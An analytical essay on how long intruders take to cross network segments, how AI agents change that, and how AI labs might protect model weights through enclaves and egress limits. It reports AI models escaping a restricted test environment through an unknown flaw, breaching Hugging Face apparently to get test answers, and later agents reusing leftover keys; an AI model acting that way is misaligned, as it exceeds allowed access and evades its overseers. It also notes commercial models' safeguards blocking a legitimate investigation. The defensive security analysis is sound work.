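Every claim that a boundary kept an intruder out depends on someone having looked for signs of a crossing and found none. Statements about the F5 intrusion show how easily such a finding can be overstated when it is repeated. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that investigators had found no indications of access to certain customer and financial systems. The security firm mnemonic told its readers that the intruder "has not gained access" to data from the same systems. That may be true, but a lack of indications doesn't establish it.

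A lack of evidence that an intruder crossed between network segments is informative only if a crossing would have left evidence. That requires a machine on the far side to have recorded that type of access, the organisation to have kept the record, and the intruder to have been unable to change it.

DigiNotar kept its certificate logs on the servers that the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering and concluded that suspicious entries could suggest what had happened, although their absence proved nothing. Some of the servers held serial numbers that matched no certificate in DigiNotar's records. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more. Because nobody knew how many, the only safe course was to revoke every certificate that the affected authorities had issued.

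In the BRICKSTORM cases, the main problem was that the intrusions had outlasted the logs. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which covers less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion. The missing part usually includes the intruder's entry and early crossings between segments. The problem isn't limited to one campaign, since the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted a median of 122 days, and so at least half of them went on for longer than 90 days.

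Finding nothing in short logs is weak evidence that an intruder stayed out, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the intruder crossed into the enclave. The crossing was equally likely on any of 393 days and would have left traces only on that day, and the logs cover the last 90 days. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance of a crossing falls only to about 44 percent. If the logs would have caught 95 percent of crossings, it would fall to about 5 percent.

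The first figure is somewhat too pessimistic if the intruder keeps using the enclave, because later visits also leave traces. It is about right if the intruder needs to copy a file only once.

Even logs kept for a long time can be incomplete. Volt Typhoon selectively deleted log entries, and the BRICKSTORM intruders created accounts to install their backdoor, then deleted the accounts. They also read a copy of a server's disk, which left no record on the server itself. The console logged the copying, but many organisations don't collect its logs centrally.

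Investigators can sometimes find evidence in places the intruder didn't think to clean. In several BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had deleted the backdoor, and Yoder and colleagues found it only in old backups. They also recommend checking a little-known Windows record of who has connected to a server, which often goes back much further than the ordinary logs. CISA points to another set of Windows entries that last longer than the security log and may reveal that somebody copied the login database. The best evidence in any of these cases is still DigiNotar's smartcard, because if the card really was in a vault, nobody could have used that key, whatever the logs contained.

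The claims that boundaries held are not equally well supported. MITRE brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and published a three-part technical account of the intrusion. F5 had CrowdStrike and Mandiant search its systems, but if the intruder was there for more than a year, their conclusions depend on how long F5 kept its logs. The Dutch ministry's network was small enough to examine thoroughly, but the public has only military intelligence's account of what it found.

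Mandiant warns that organisations that can't show what an intruder did risk having to disclose a worst-case theft that may not have happened. Some network boundaries have probably stopped intruders without anyone being able to prove it.

### Which intrusions become public

Public cases of long intrusions overrepresent those in which the intruder crossed from one segment to another, because crossings cause damage and so make news. An intruder who spends a year in an office segment and gets no further may be mentioned only in an internal report, and one whom defenders remove from a single laptop may not be recorded at all. The public cases therefore make segmentation look less effective than it is.

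However, intruders may have crossed many network boundaries without being discovered. The state that hacked the Dutch ministry's network used the same flaw to get into at least 20,000 firewalls around the world, 14,000 of them before the manufacturer disclosed the flaw. It later installed malware at the targets it found interesting, and the manufacturer's update didn't remove that malware. Dutch NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices* says the hackers may still be inside the systems of many victims. Investigators found that the boundary had held in one small network, but there may be hundreds of others that nobody has checked.

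The BRICKSTORM malware campaign may be similar. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* describes dozens of affected organisations and attacks going back at least three years, and reports that officials have a limited view of the campaign. Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least another two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

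A crossing between network segments can stay secret from the public long after it is discovered. In late 2023, the newspaper NRC reported that Chinese hackers had access to the Dutch chipmaker NXP for more than two years from late 2017 (NL Times). F5 kept its intrusion quiet for two months at the request of the US Justice Department (RH-ISAC's *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code*). Governments are often even more secretive, and The Record calls the Dutch ministry's announcement rare.

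The two biases combine in a simple way:

odds of a crossing among public cases = true odds × (discovery rate for crossings ÷ discovery rate for contained intrusions) × (publication rate for crossings ÷ publication rate for contained intrusions)

Suppose there are 400 long intrusions, of which half cross an important network boundary and half are contained. Defenders discover a quarter of the crossings and half of the contained intrusions. Victims publish 40 percent of the crossings they discover and 5 percent of the contained intrusions they discover. The public hears of 20 crossings and 5 contained intrusions, so segmentation seems to fail 80 percent of the time when it fails 50 percent of the time.

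If defenders discover only 5 percent of the crossings, the public hears of 4 crossings and 5 contained intrusions, and the apparent failure rate drops to 44 percent even though the boundaries haven't changed. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. It isn't even clear whether crossing a boundary makes an intruder easier or harder to find, because an intruder on more machines leaves more traces but also has more power to erase them.

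Some intrusions reported as contained will have crossed into other segments without anyone noticing. Victims also usually have an interest in reporting that the damage was limited. The accounts of the intrusions at MITRE, F5 and the Dutch ministry all come at least partly from the organisation that was attacked, whereas the most damaging findings about DigiNotar came from investigators working for the Dutch government. Counting public cases therefore doesn't give a meaningful success rate for segmentation. The cases are more useful for learning how intruders cross between segments.

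### Does every boundary fall eventually?

The view that segmentation only slows intruders down depends on some intruders being patient, and some plainly are. Volt Typhoon has gone back to the same organisations for years, and the BRICKSTORM intruders planned for being evicted. These cases give a company no reason to assume that a state will give up after a few months.

There is less support for the claim that such intruders eventually cross every boundary. Most of the crossings that investigators could trace didn't require years of waiting. DigiNotar's certificate segment kept the intruder out for two weeks. At other victims, the intruder had an administrator's password or controlled a management console, and the boundary had been weak from the start. These failures show that a state can cross a boundary when the same login or console works on both sides.

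As in CISA's exercises, the barriers that held usually required access the intruder didn't already have. The Dutch research network was separate from the rest of the ministry's systems, and DigiNotar's payment key needed a card kept in a vault. But none of these cases documents a state's years-long attempt, whether successful or not, to break into a strict enclave with its own logins and hardware.

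Physical separation can also fail. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. It was a top-priority operation against a single site. It shows that a state can cross an air gap, but it's hard to know how often such attempts fail because most failures would stay secret.

The cases in which boundaries held were too short to show whether segmentation stops a patient intruder or only slows one down. By the arithmetic used for CISA's exercises, if a boundary holds for a given time, that rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only average crossing times shorter than about a third of that time. MITRE's boundary withstood about a month of known attempts, which rules out averages below ten days. If F5's intruder spent a full year trying to reach the NGINX code, that rules out averages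 below four months.

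## How do AI agents change the time it takes to cross segments?

Delay protects a network partly because skilled attackers are scarce. Even a state has a limited number of people who can get through a well-defended boundary, and while they spend months on one network, they can't work on others. AI agents, programs in which an AI model plans and carries out a long task by itself, remove much of this limit. They can work through nights and weekends, and an attacker can run more of them by renting more computers.

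Agents raise λ, the crossing rate in the race between crossing and eviction. The archive at the hypothetical company had six permitted connections. Suppose a human attacker works on one at a time and needs 30 days on average to get through. If agents attack all six at once at the same pace, and the routes are independent, the first success comes after five days on average. With eviction after 10 days on average, the chance of crossing four such boundaries rises from 0.4 percent to about 20 percent. To bring the chance back to 0.4 percent, the defenders would have to evict intruders after 40 hours on average.

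Agents can also attack many compartments at once, and the bound on the expected loss then fails.

Some crossings don't get faster. If the only way through is an administrator's session, and the administrator logs in once a month, an agent has to wait as long as anyone else. But an agent can save time when openings are brief and unpredictable, because it can check for them constantly. Suppose staff open a firewall exception for one hour a month, at an unpredictable time. An intruder who checks once a day has a 1 in 24 chance of catching each opening, so the average wait is about two years. An agent that checks every few minutes catches the first one. Frequent checks produce a lot of blocked connections, though, which defenders can look for.

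*Machine Speed is a lie*, a 2026 post by MalwareTech, points out that "machine speed" is not new, because malware spread by itself long before AI agents existed. WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware, moved between networks and between computers inside them without human help, and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines. But it relied on one flaw in one file-sharing service, so a boundary that blocked that service stopped it, whereas an AI agent can look for another route.

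### AI agents on simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of its older ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on that range and on a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

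The models got further with a larger computing budget, which is their closest equivalent to an intruder's patience. Progress was log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in budget brought about the same amount of extra progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. This partly supports the delay view, since an attacker who keeps adding compute keeps advancing, but the compute required rises steeply. If the first tenfold increase gains four steps, gaining the next four takes another tenfold increase, or 100 times the original budget.

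In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The model finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate login systems for the office, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and security software on the machines. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research system. AISI did not build in an attack route, so the number of steps is not fixed.

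| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given by Computing | Not given by Computing |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this range is at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

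The result counts against the containment view, because both newer models got through the boundaries that GPT-5.6 Sol never crossed. Zero Energy had several of the protections that CISA's red teams found missing, including separate login systems and a dedicated administrator workstation. CISA's teams relied mostly on weaknesses that an organisation can fix, whereas the models did their own security research and devised new techniques when the obvious routes were closed.

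However, no person or AI investigated alerts or tried to evict the models. Only automatic security software was running, so AISI measured λ with μ close to zero. If an attack takes 15.4 hours and eviction comes at a constant rate, defenders need to evict intruders in an average of about 22 hours to have an even chance of stopping it, or under seven hours to have a nine in ten chance. By comparison, the median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for 14 days.

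Zorz lists other caveats from AISI's report. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first taking over the outer machines, so they had fewer boundaries to cross than AISI intended. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, though this caveat matters less when the attacker is a state with its own models.

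The network was also small, with no real users and none of the clutter that builds up in old systems. The lack of clutter probably made the test harder in one way, because forgotten accounts and old passwords helped CISA's teams a great deal. But a real company would have many more machines to search and staff who might notice something odd.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar progress, with average success on a set of multi-step attack scenarios rising from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate set that uses real software and hardware. Getting into a strict enclave might require solving problems of that kind, so some boundaries may still be too hard for AI agents to cross.

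The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion unaided. When the firm gave the fifteenth-ranked model an attack harness, software that helps a model carry out an attack, that model matched Mythos (The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*). A company therefore can't estimate how quickly attackers will cross its segments just from which models they can get.

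RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests are much more complex and expensive. Without defenders, the ranges can show that crossing segments has become easy, but they give little indication of how often an agent would complete a set of crossings before somebody removed it.

### What attackers have done with agents so far

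Attackers outside the laboratory have been slower to use AI to cross network boundaries. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 percent had used it for lateral movement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and predate the models that solved Zero Energy.

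As of 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said AI was increasing attackers' speed, scale and persistence, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, attackers seem to be using agents mainly to get through weak defences faster.

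### The models that left a test environment

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had left a restricted test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack software, with their usual safeguards reduced. The evidence suggests the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

The environment had no direct internet access, but the models could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and they got out through a previously unknown flaw in that service. Update servers create the same problem in an ordinary company. The incident adds to the evidence from CISA's published exercises, none of which involved an unknown flaw at an internal boundary.

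OpenAI's later technical report dates the start of the escape to 8 July and the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder moving into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*, the models carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, which averages about five a minute.

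Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and had only read data in two of them.

OpenAI's defenders were slower than its models. The alert that led them to the intrusion came on 19 July, eleven days after the escape began and six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. A monitoring tool had flagged scanning inside the research environment on 27 June. Staff traced it to a security evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Faster detection would not have helped much at that point, because staff had already seen the alert and decided not to act.

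The incident also shows why eviction is difficult. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator access. In RAND's own tests, one model used a different model's earlier progress, which saved time and money. Agents can therefore make progress over months even if each one runs for only a few hours. Defenders have to remove whatever the agents left behind as well as the agents themselves.

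That clean-up can take a lot of work. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its staff couldn't tell leftover test code from real malware.

This incident shows that agents can cross real boundaries between organisations within days. However, the models were pursuing a narrow goal, not trying to stay hidden for months on behalf of a state, and there is no sign that anyone had told them to keep access for later. A patient intruder would probably work more slowly than five actions a minute to avoid detection.

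### Twelve hours inside Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws.

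凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, gives the fullest account of Anthropic's response. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models.

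Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the commercial tools. The 12-hour figure leaves out those failed attempts, so it is a poor estimate of how long a crossing takes. But an attacker needs only one working route, and Anthropic had connected other companies' software to its internal systems. Alex Stamos, a security chief who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation, said that connected applications cause problems for companies generally but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

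The weights appear to have been safe, but the incident doesn't show that the boundary around them would hold under attack. Cathedral said it kept its access to data to a minimum, so its agents may never have tried to get further. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the finding and of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

Cathedral reached internal chats about advanced AI models. For a laboratory worried about algorithmic insights as well as weights, leaked chats are more serious than leaked salary records, although their value depends on what they contained.

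Anthropic reacted much faster than OpenAI had in July. Its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. An intruder who needs a month for each further crossing rarely completes one when defenders respond that fast. But the agents had already reached sensitive data, and the incident ended too soon to show whether they could have come back unnoticed over the following months.

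### Have defenders gained as much speed?

AI has made defenders better at detecting and analysing attacks. At Hugging Face, it sorted security alerts and helped the company spot the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

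An attacker that works all weekend has an advantage over a company whose staff are off. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Defenders can also use AI to look for forgotten routes before an attacker finds them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using models to search the institute's own cloud systems for mistakes. OpenAI recommends running such searches continuously, because small changes made days or weeks apart can combine to open a gap.

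The owner of a network has an advantage over an intruder, who has to discover the rules by probing. The owner can give an agent the firewall rules, the list of accounts and the login records. An agent searching these would probably have found the eight-year-old passwords at the federal organisation CISA tested. The owner can also check a proposed change before it takes effect, so the hour-long exception in the earlier example could be stopped before it opens.

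Software makers are fixing flaws faster too. Martin reports that the project behind the Linux operating system patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Once organisations install the patches, intruders will find it harder to exploit software flaws, but patching doesn't stop an administrator from logging in to the wrong machine.

Removing an intruder is harder to automate than attacking. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at NCSC, argued that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". Martin (2026) summarises the reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when an attack works, and a failed attempt usually has little consequence for the attacker. Defenders often have no clear sign that an action worked, and they are changing systems people are using. A bad firewall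 rule can do as much damage as the attack it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh the decision.

That decision is harder for some machines than for others. Isolating one phished workstation, as the water utility's staff did, inconveniences one person, but shutting down a management server can take hundreds of systems offline.

If the research segment can run for a day without its connection to the office, software can cut that connection as soon as it detects something suspicious, and staff can restore it if the alarm was false. NCSC suggests judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Cutting off one segment does well on several of these criteria if the company has arranged its work so that other segments don't immediately stop.

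NCSC plans a national system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. When announcing it, NCSC warned that attackers can already use AI to cut reconnaissance from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. But Chismon said in September that automated defence wasn't ready to be relied on, and that organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way while researchers work on it.

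The available evidence suggests that AI agents have sped up attackers more than defenders, at least when the defenders' task is to evict an intruder. The evidence is uneven, because the attackers' gains come mostly from tests on ranges with no defenders, and the defenders' gains come from a few companies' accounts of their own work.

Waiting for human approval also limits how much AI can speed up defenders. Suppose eviction takes ten days on average, nine to find and analyse the intrusion and one to get permission to act. If AI cuts the nine days to an hour, eviction still takes 25 hours on average. An intruder who needs 15.4 hours, like the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, would still finish before being evicted slightly more than half the time. If the company authorised software in advance to isolate the segment, and the whole response took two hours on average, the intruder would finish first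 less than once in a thousand attempts.

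## How much could an intruder take from a segmented AI lab?

An intruder who reaches a lab's most valuable files still has to get them out. The time this takes depends on the size of the files and how fast data can leave the network, so an egress limit delays the theft of model weights, which are large, much more than the theft of research notes.

### The strictest published design

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a network meant to reach RAND's top security level. The standard is a first draft (version 0.1) from a non-profit task force that wants AI labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not every contributor necessarily endorses all of it.

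The assumed attacker is RAND's strongest class, about a thousand experts with years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion.

The design puts one boundary inside another. The outer boundary is an air gap around the whole research network, which can include several buildings, even in different cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The research network contains weight enclaves, which hold the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train and run the models.

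An enclave runs only software that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Most experiments happen outside the enclaves, on confined machines in the wider research network. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

The most unusual part is a physical egress limit. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights takes too long to be practical "even if attempts go undetected". The containment view depends on this kind of limit, which reduces losses without relying on detection. The limit also applies regardless of who is logged in. Similarly, most of the boundaries that held in CISA's exercises required something an intruder couldn't get by controlling the login system.

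The design has a large drawback. The research network has no outside connections, so the models in it can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking of a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and earns more from a model's internal work than from selling access to it. The design addresses jbash's worry about protecting a file in use, but only for a laboratory that can do without customers for its best model.

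Training a model across several sites may also become impossible. The sites normally exchange updates to the weights throughout training, and one full update can be as large as the model. An egress limit that blocks theft would therefore block these updates too, and staff would have to use encrypted drives to carry anything larger than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training "may prove infeasible" or need very different methods, and speculatively suggest exchanging updates once a day on physical media.

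The egress limit doesn't cover those drives, and a single drive can hold a whole model. The model's safety then depends on the encryption keys and the people who carry the drive.

Even if a lab runs only approved code, an attacker could combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this, and that chip makers need years to add new security features.

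### How long would it take to copy the weights?

Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how low the egress limit should be, since that depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. The basic calculation is simple:

time to copy = size in bits ÷ bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Egress limit | 2-terabyte model | 100-kilobyte research note |
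|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 0.0008 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 0.008 seconds |
| 16 megabits per second | 11.6 days | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5.1 years | 8 seconds |

A laboratory can't simply choose the bottom row, because its own traffic has to fit through the same connection. Suppose 10,000 AI agents on the research network use a model in the enclave, which produces 50 tokens (fragments of words, about 4 bytes each) a second for each agent. That output alone needs 16 megabits per second. A connection that fast would let an intruder copy the weights out in under 12 days.

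Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the output leaves the enclave. If that reasoning makes up nine tenths of the text, the laboratory needs only 1.6 megabits per second of outbound bandwidth, and copying the weights at that rate takes about 116 days. They acknowledge that an egress limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

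An intruder also has to share the connection. If ordinary work fills 90 percent of it, copying the file takes ten times as long, unless the intruder slows other people's work and risks being noticed. The intruder could shrink the file first, but would have to do that inside the enclave, where unapproved code isn't supposed to run. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut 185 days to 46, though the model would lose some quality.

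The copying time matters most when compared with the time to eviction. If eviction comes at a constant rate μ, an intruder who needs T days to copy the file has a chance of e^(−μT) of finishing in one stay. Counting from the start of the copying:

| Egress limit | Eviction after 10 days on average | After 90 days | After 393 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 83% | 98% | Over 99% |
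| 16 megabits per second | 31% | 88% | 97% |
| 1 megabit per second | About 1 in 100 million | 13% | 62% |

The last column uses the average length of the BRICKSTORM intrusions. An intruder who stayed that long would probably get the whole model even if limited to 1 megabit per second. If the lab evicts the intruder after 10 days, the same limit makes it practically impossible to take the whole model in one stay.

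But an evicted intruder keeps the part of the file it has already copied. If it can return and continue, eviction only delays the theft by the time it spends outside. At 1 megabit per second, with eviction after 10 days on average, the intruder would be evicted about 18 times before finishing. The theft would take six months if the intruder could return at once each time, and about five years if it took 90 days to get back into the enclave each time.

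Under an egress limit, the loss can therefore keep growing, but only as fast as the limit allows. This lets the laboratory calculate how long an intruder would need, at least, to take a given amount of data. Most boundaries don't allow such a calculation, since nobody knows in advance how long an intruder will need to find a password or a software flaw.

### What if the laboratory replaces the model first?

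An intruder copying at 1 megabit per second has about two thirds of the file after 120 days. If the lab then replaces the model and deletes the old weights, the intruder has to start again with the new ones.

A laboratory that did this every 90 days could set its egress limit just below 2 megabits per second, and no intruder would finish copying a current model through that connection. This would come close to stopping the theft of weights entirely, even if nobody detected the intruder. The method fails if the old file stays in the enclave, and laboratories have good reasons to keep old models, such as customers who still use them. It could also fail if the new model is only a light revision of the old one, because the intruder might need to copy only the changes.

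A complete copy of an old model may still be valuable to an intruder. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) listed no internal model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had Claude Mythos 5, which its tests showed to be a meaningful leap in offensive cyber capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had a stronger model it didn't intend to release.

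Suppose Opus 4.6 took up 2 terabytes, and a thief had started copying it in February at 1 megabit per second. The thief would have finished in August, when Anthropic was already using better models, so a state trying to keep up with Anthropic would have gained fairly little. But the thief could have run the stolen model without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring, and a six-month-old model would be good enough for some purposes.

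The value of an old copy also depends on what anyone can download legally. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3, an openly available model, is as capable as Mythos 5. That is a passing opinion rather than a test result, but if open models are nearly that good, few states would spend six months stealing an older model.

### Research notes are too small to slow down

A 100-kilobyte note holds about 15,000 words. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder could send out 108,000 of these notes a day. To slow the intruder to one note a day, the lab would have to limit the connection to about 9 bits per second, which is slower than people type.

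Saving bandwidth can even mean sending research secrets out of the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that models inside it could send out high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out. That helps protect the weights, but even a short experiment plan can contain an algorithmic insight. Once the plan leaves the enclave, its protection depends on the outer air gap, building security and the people who work in the buildings.

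RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the insights that its earlier report on weights left out. It lists 44 ways to steal them, most of which also apply to weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of an employee in conversation and getting it from former staff.

Twenty experts helped to assess which methods were feasible for five classes of attacker. They rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs with a few days and $1,000. Amateurs could also exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These ratings are judgements, not measured leak rates, but they are plausible. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak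 through an overheard phone call.

A stolen insight may be worth more than a stolen model to a well-equipped state, which can apply it to every model it trains, but it is worth less to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If a laboratory's unpublished techniques improve at that pace, an intruder who reads them for a year could reduce the computing it needs by almost two thirds.

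### What does a compartment limit?

Nobody can put all of a laboratory's insights in one enclave, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalization their central principle. They divide the insights into groups and separate the groups more strictly at each higher security level.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company in which one team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr. Chen, on another team, chooses the training data and needs to know how it affects the recipe's efficiency. The table shows what an intruder could learn about the recipe by taking over Dr. Chen's account or her team's systems.

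| Level and intended attacker | How the company separates the teams | What the intruder can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | It has ordinary login security but no compartments | The whole recipe |
| 2: opportunistic professionals | Managers share only what other teams need | A summary |
| 3: criminal groups and insiders | Software enforces access lists and logs transfers between compartments | A summary without the recipe's techniques; unusual requests raise an alert |
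| 4: most state operations | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and two people approve each transfer | The same kind of summary, marked so that the company can trace a leak |
| 5: top-priority state operations | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers | The same kind of summary, which staff carry over on physical media |

At the fourth level, an attacker with full control of the data team's servers can take the summary, which is useful in itself, but not the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that such an attacker learns nothing about the recipe, which is slightly too strong given the summary. At the fifth level, the attacker needs a separate operation against each compartment, so the effort of taking everything grows with the number of compartments.

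Compartments mainly reduce how much each leak exposes, and may not make leaks less frequent. Suppose a laboratory has 500 researchers, and each has a 0.2 percent chance per year of leaking everything they know, whether on purpose or by accident. If they all know everything, the laboratory has a 63 percent chance of leaking all its secrets within a year. If it divides them into 20 compartments of 25 people, each compartment has about a 5 percent chance of leaking. The chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 63 percent, but the expected share of the laboratory's secrets that leaks falls from 63 percent to 5 percent.

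That benefit shrinks quickly when people need access to more than one compartment. If each researcher belongs to four compartments, then each compartment has 100 members and the expected loss rises to 18 percent a year.

The protection from segmentation shrinks over time. A compartment of 25 people has about a 39 percent chance of leaking at least once in ten years. This may be tolerable for insights, because other researchers will often have published or rediscovered a technique long before then. The yearly risk matters more for a patient intruder who wants this year's techniques.

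The calculation assumes that knowledge stays inside its compartment, which is hard to ensure. If someone pastes the recipe into a company-wide chat channel, an intruder can get it through any account that can read the channel. Shared code can also expose knowledge across compartments. A training program may combine the work of several teams, and the engineers who run it may need to read its code, so an intruder in the code repository could collect insights from several compartments without entering any of them.

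People also carry knowledge when they change teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a waiting period at the highest level before someone moves between sensitive compartments, but the person will still remember what they learned.

AI assistants that can search most of the lab's code make leaks between compartments more likely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant could reveal a compartment's contents to an employee who isn't allowed to see them. An intruder using that employee's account could get them the same way. To prevent this, the lab would have to limit the assistant to the permissions of the person using it.

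A compartment therefore restricts what an intruder can read, but not for how long.

### What attackers does Anthropic claim to resist?

Anthropic's public claims fall well short of the level that Thiergart and colleagues describe. In May 2025, the company introduced stronger protections with its model Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and "preliminary" egress limits.

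Anthropic's longer report on the same measures includes network segmentation. The company expects its egress limits eventually to be low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its other security. The report doesn't give the transfer rates these limits allow, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's network. Anthropic also says it may eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks.

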